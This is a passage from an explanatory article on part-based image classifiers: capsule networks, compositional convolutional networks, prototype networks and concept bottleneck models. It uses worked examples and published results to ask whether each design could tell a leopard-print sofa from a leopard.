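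The full method replaces these offsets with matrices that also handle rotation and size. When the whole leopard turns upside down, the predictions all turn with it, so they still agree. A working capsule network would therefore recognise Khurshudov's cat on the ceiling as a cat, and its output would also show that the cat is upside down.

The 2011 experiments covered only the lowest level and did not yet combine parts into wholes. The researchers trained a network on pairs of digit images, giving it the shift between the two, and found that its capsules learned to output positions that moved by that amount.

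### Routing by agreement

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, took that step with a classifier called CapsNet. Each capsule outputs a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. Its length gives the probability that the part or object is present, and its direction encodes the pose. Each part multiplies its arrow by learned weights to make a prediction for every possible object. The network then decides in a few rounds which object each part belongs to:

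1. Each part divides its output equally among the objects.
2. Each object adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by these shares.
3. The network rescales the sum. If its length is L, the new length is L² ÷ (1 + L²), which is always below 1.
4. For each part and object, the network calculates the scalar product of the prediction and the object's arrow, which is large when they point the same way, and adds it to a running total.
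5. A softmax over each part's totals gives its new shares, and the next round begins at the second step.

Suppose a head and a tail could each belong to a leopard or a couch, and every prediction is 2 units long. Their predictions for "couch" point in opposite directions, so they always cancel. If their predictions for "leopard" point the same way, the first sum has length 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which the network rescales to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The scalar product is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so each part's share for "leopard" rises to exp(1.6) ÷ (exp(1.6) + 1), or 83 percent. The table continues this example and adds one in which the two "leopard" predictions are at right angles.

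| Round | Parts agree: share | Parts agree: "leopard" length | Right angles: share | Right angles: "leopard" length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.92 | 72% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.94 | 89% | 0.86 |

In the last column, the head and tail predict different poses for the leopard, yet "leopard" still gets a probability of 0.86. Each part has to divide its whole output among the available objects, so an object without a strong competitor receives most of it. The network could learn predictions that cancel when parts are out of place, which would prevent this, but the routing procedure doesn't guarantee it.

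CapsNet made fewer errors on handwritten digits than an ordinary convolutional network. Its error rate was 0.25 percent on single digits, compared with 0.39 percent for the ordinary network, and 5.2 percent on pairs of overlapping digits, compared with 8.1 percent. On digits that were slightly rotated, stretched or slanted in ways absent from the training set, it got 79 percent right and the ordinary network 66 percent. On single digits, three rounds of routing did better than one only when CapsNet was also trained to redraw each digit from its capsule's output.

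### Capsules under closer inspection

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, argued that Sabour and colleagues had compared CapsNet with a weak baseline. Their own convolutional network used the same two convolutional layers as CapsNet, then averaged the responses over all positions, as ResNet-50 does. They stopped training each network when it reached about 99.2 percent accuracy on ordinary digits, so that the scores on distorted digits would be comparable.

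| Network | Parameters (millions) | Distorted digits right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network from 2017 | 35.4 | 66 |
| CapsNet | 13.5 | 79 |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 | 81.8 |
| Capsules without routing, shared weights | 7.5 | 93.2 |
| Convolutional network with averaging | 5.3 | 94.1 |

The best network in the table discards position more completely in its last step than the others do. Removing the routing also helped CapsNet. On overlapping digits, a different convolutional network with larger filters scored 97.1 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for CapsNet.

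There are some good arguments in defence of capsules. The averaging network did much worse than CapsNet on overlapping digits, and Gu and colleagues accept that no single convolutional network beat CapsNet at everything. Mild distortion also leaves every stroke of a digit attached to its neighbours, so a network can classify the digit correctly without checking how the strokes are arranged. Testing whether capsules check this arrangement, as they are designed to, would require cutting up the digits and putting the strokes in the wrong places.

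In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues trained 121 capsule networks of different sizes on digits and on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and checked whether the capsules stood for parts. If they did, each capsule should be active only when its part is in the picture, and it should send its output to different objects in different pictures.

Researchers found that in a five-layer capsule network trained on digits, all 16 capsules in the first layer were active for every picture. For capsules in the second and third layers, routing effectively chose between fewer than two capsules in the layer above, whatever the picture showed. In the fourth layer, 63 percent of the capsules had become permanently inactive. They traced this to training, which changes a capsule's outgoing weights in proportion to its output, so a capsule with almost no output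 and very small weights hardly changes again. Networks that gave every connection the same fixed share were more accurate than those that used routing. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (2019) had already reported that routing rarely changed the answer.

The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues found in the literature classified 60.07 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which ignores how the patches are arranged, does slightly better. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested only the original routing method, so other versions might avoid some of these problems. They expect similar problems, though, wherever a softmax divides a capsule's output among the capsules in the next layer.

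Later designs have removed some of the obstacles. *An Algorithm for Routing Vectors in Sequences* (2022) describes a way to route a million capsules of 1,024 numbers each in under 18 gigabytes of memory, and reports competitive accuracy on image benchmarks. In *Masked Capsule Autoencoders* (2024), Everett, Zhong and Leontidis pretrained capsules to fill in hidden areas of images, which improved results by 9 percent on ten ImageNet classes. *MSPCaps* (2025) combines capsules of several sizes, keeps the pairs that agree most, and reports more resistance to adversarial attacks than CapsNet. CapsNet is a weak baseline, however, because earlier researchers had found it as easy to fool as a convolutional network.

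Some researchers have changed how the voting works. Stacked capsule autoencoders predict the poses of the parts from the object instead of the reverse. *Shifting Capsule Networks from the Cloud to the Deep Edge* (2021) reports that, without labels, they reached 98.7 percent accuracy on handwritten digits but only 55 percent on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. In *Modern GLOM* (2026), each part keeps its own copy of the vector for the whole instead of voting for a single shared object. A lip and an ear would both carry a vector for "face", and a clustering program groups the parts whose copies match.

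No published study appears to have tested capsule networks on cue-conflict images or patterned furniture. In principle, the design is suited to recognizing a patterned sofa, because Sabour and colleagues list texture among the properties that a capsule can record separately from whether its object is present. A "couch" capsule could be fully active and also record rosettes. But success on handwritten digits, which have no surface pattern, is not evidence that training would produce such a capsule.

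### How a missing head can count as hidden

Compositional convolutional networks include a calculation designed for partly hidden objects, such as a leopard behind a tree, but one of these networks came last in Kassaw and colleagues' test with partly hidden animals and objects. Kortylewski, He and colleagues describe the calculation in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. The networks keep the filters of an ordinary network such as VGG-16 and replace its final layers with an explicit model of where an object's parts should be.

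The model has a dictionary of typical feature patterns, which a program finds by grouping similar responses to the training pictures. For each class, a map gives the patterns to expect at each position, such as wheels near the bottom of a car. Since a car looks different from the front and the side, each class has four maps. The researchers also use pictures that contain none of the target objects to learn which patterns turn up in the world at large. At every position, the program takes whichever explanation fits better:

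score = sum over positions of the larger of (fit of the class's map, fit of "something else")

The fits are logarithms of probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better. The program scores each class by the best of its four maps and chooses the class with the best score.

In an invented example, a leopard's map covers ten positions, two of them for the head. The fit is −1 for a pattern in its expected place, −9 for an unexpected pattern, and −4 for "something else" at every position.

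| Picture | "Leopard", map only | "Leopard", with "something else" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole leopard | −10 | −10 |
| Leopard with its head behind a tree | −26 | −16 |
| Leopard with no head, wall in its place | −26 | −16 |
| Sofa, print in six of the expected places | −42 | −22 |

Without the second explanation, hiding the head lowers the leopard's score by 16 points, which could be enough to put another class ahead. With it, the score drops by only 6 points, because the program can treat the tree as an object in front of the leopard.

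But the program treats every unexpected pattern as something covering the object. It doesn't check whether anything is in front of the leopard, so a headless leopard against a wall gets the same score as one whose head is behind a tree. The sofa also scores better as a leopard, because the program counts its missing head and paws as covered. If the map for "couch" expects plain cloth, the program will count the leopard print as something covering the couch. Only the four positions with arms and legs then match "couch", which scores 4 × −1 + 6 × −4 = −28, worse than the −22 for "leopard". A map learned from sofas with many kinds of upholstery might do better.

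The method works well on vehicles. The next table gives accuracy in percent on real photographs of vehicles partly hidden by other objects. The models were trained on unobstructed photographs from the same collection, and for the last two rows the training set also included pictures with artificial obstructions. The ResNeXt results come from the longer version of *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*.

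| Network | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 |
| VGG-16, compositional | 99.4 | 95.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| ResNeXt | 99.5 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 73.9 |
| ResNeXt, compositional | 99.0 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| ResNeXt, obstructed training | 99.6 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| ResNeXt, compositional, obstructed training | 99.0 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 91.8 |

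The compositional ResNeXt leads the ordinary one by 18 points on the most heavily obstructed vehicles when neither has trained on obstructed pictures. When both have, the lead shrinks to under 3 points, or two pictures out of only 73. Ordinary networks can apparently learn most of this skill from obstructed examples, although the compositional network has the advantage of not needing them.

The explicit model contributes to the gain. Two extra penalties during training keep the dictionary and maps consistent with the network's actual responses. When the researchers removed both penalties, average accuracy on vehicles with artificial obstructions fell from 94.1 to 84.4 percent, close to the ordinary ResNeXt's 83.4. Locating the obstruction explains only part of the gain. The versions built on VGG-16 located obstructions more accurately than those built on ResNeXt, but the best ResNeXt version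 classified more pictures correctly. The researchers suggest that ResNeXt's features change little when something covers part of the object, which helps the network classify the object but makes the covered area harder to detect.

The compositional network's advantage is smaller on a wider range of objects. With 100 ImageNet classes and pasted-on obstructions hiding 60 to 80 percent of the object, a compositional ResNeXt got 16.0 percent right and an ordinary one 10.5 percent. With nothing hidden, the compositional network got 94.2 percent right and the ordinary one 97.1 percent. The researchers expect better results from modelling flexible objects such as animals. A map of fixed positions fits a bus seen from the side much better than a leopard, whose posture varies.

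Kortylewski and colleagues also checked whether the dictionary contains real parts by comparing its patterns with hand-drawn part labels. More of the patterns than of the network's original features matched vehicle parts such as doors, and matches with irrelevant things such as pots disappeared. But the dictionary groups patches that look alike, and one of its patterns is the number sticker on a car. A dictionary learned from leopards would probably include a patch of rosettes. Both papers put textures on some of the boxes that cover the vehicles but never on the vehicles themselves, so neither tests the problem of the leopard-print sofa.

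### Prototypes that match by resemblance

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that justifies each answer by showing similar patches of training pictures. It needs only class labels for training, during which it stores a set of prototypes for each class. Each prototype is a patch of a training picture, as represented by the convolutional layers. To classify a new picture, ProtoPNet finds the patch in it that best matches each prototype and adds up the evidence for each class.

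*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes ProtoPNet identifying a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like one stored sparrow's head and its wing bars look like another's. ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same kind of network without these stored examples, called prototypes. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) presents a model that arranges prototypes as a series of yes-or-no questions. This model classified birds and cars better than ProtoPNet did, with a tenth as many prototypes.

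Only the best match for each prototype counts, so a large patterned area can't outweigh everything else through its size, as it could in a BagNet. The sofa's cover counts only once towards a "jaguar flank" prototype. Suppose a perfect match scores 5 points, "jaguar" has prototypes for a head, a flank and a tail, and "couch" has prototypes for an arm, a cushion and a leg. The sofa might score 5 for the flank and 0.5 each for the head and tail, a total of 6 for "jaguar". If its arm and leg score 3 each and its oddly patterned cushion scores 1, the total for "couch" is 7, and the sofa is classified correctly.

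This works only if training produces a varied set of prototypes. If two of the three prototypes for "jaguar" are patches of coat, the sofa scores 10.5 for "jaguar". Training can favor coat patches because they help separate jaguars from leopards. The network also ignores how the matching patches are arranged, so the right parts in a jumble would score as high as a whole animal.

People who looked at the matching patches supplied the word "head" in the sparrow example. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) says only that a prototype "seems to be" comparing heads. A patch from a sparrow's head also has a colour, a pattern of streaks and perhaps some sky behind it, and the network could be matching any of these. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore proposes to explain the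 prototypes themselves. The title of a later paper on the challenges facing these models, *This looks like what?* (2025), suggests that the problem remains.

There seems to be no published test of prototype networks on patterned furniture. Their success on birds doesn't show that they would classify it correctly, since many bird species differ mainly in their plumage and a network that matches surface patterns will do well on them. If a prototype network did label the sofa a jaguar, it could at least show the user the patch of jaguar coat that it had matched to a cushion. The user would then see the mistake at once, which CaffeNet's output of "290" didn't allow.

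### Concepts with names

A concept bottleneck model gives its intermediate units names from the start. People label the training pictures with attributes, such as "wing colour" for birds or "bone spurs" for X-rays. One part of the network learns to predict these concepts from the picture, and a second part predicts the class from the concepts alone:

predicted class = f(g(picture)), where g gives the concepts

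*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that its models are about as accurate as ordinary networks. A user can correct a wrong concept and get a new prediction. For example, if the model wrongly detected a head on the sofa, the user could change that entry to "no head".

A missing part can count as evidence here, as the proposed second look requires. Suppose the score for "leopard" starts at −4 and gains 3 for rosettes, 4 for a head and 2 for a tail, and the classifier accepts any score above zero. A whole leopard scores 5. The sofa has only rosettes, so it scores −1 and the classifier rejects it. But a leopard's flank that fills the frame also scores −1. To separate the two, the list needs another concept, such as whether the place where a head would be is in view, and somebody has to label it.

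*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that concept labels are expensive. Some newer versions avoid them by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to relate images to words for the concepts.

There is reason to doubt that the units detect the concepts they are named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced predictions back to the picture and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Such methods are indirect, as with the highlighted stripes on the nyala. Still, a unit could plausibly learn the wrong feature. If every training picture with rosettes also has a cat's head in it, a unit can predict "head" correctly by detecting rosettes. It would then predict a head on the sofa, and the second part of the model would have no way to correct the error.

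A unit can also carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the unit for "head" gives 0.93 for leopards and 0.97 for jaguars. Both values mean "yes", but the second part of the model could use the difference to tell the two cats apart, even though both have heads. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes this to ordinary training, which requires only that the concept can be predicted from the unit, so the unit can hold other information too. The paper's "minimal" version also trains the model to predict the unit from the concept, which discourages extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also examines leakage.

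A simpler precaution is to train the second part on the true yes-or-no labels instead of the first part's predictions, so it never learns to use small differences such as 0.93 versus 0.97. This doesn't help with a "head" unit that detects rosettes, because that error arises in the first part. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines the practical value of these models.

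None of these papers appears to test concept bottlenecks on patterned furniture. Because the model predicts each concept separately, testing it on a leopard-print sofa would show whether its concept units detect what they are named for. A correct model would predict rosettes but no head. If it also predicted a head and a tail, the units for those parts would have learned to respond to the coat.

### Arrangement without built-in parts

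So far, the networks that respond most clearly to the arrangement of parts use none of these designs. DINOv2, which learned without labels, solved most of Doshi and colleagues' anagrams. Its answers don't show whether it has separate units for heads and paws. The anagrams also all have the same painted surface, so they don't test whether DINOv2 would classify a sofa by its shape or by the print on its cover.

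Cue-conflict images could test this, both for DINOv2 and for the part-based designs, but the standard set can give misleading results. Doshi and colleagues found that removing the background texture from the test images raised an unchanged network's shape bias about as much as training the network on repainted photographs did. A capsule or prototype network that scores high on the standard images might therefore only have learned to ignore the background. A fair test would keep the misleading texture inside the object's outline, as on the sofa, and include the same object with a plain surface.
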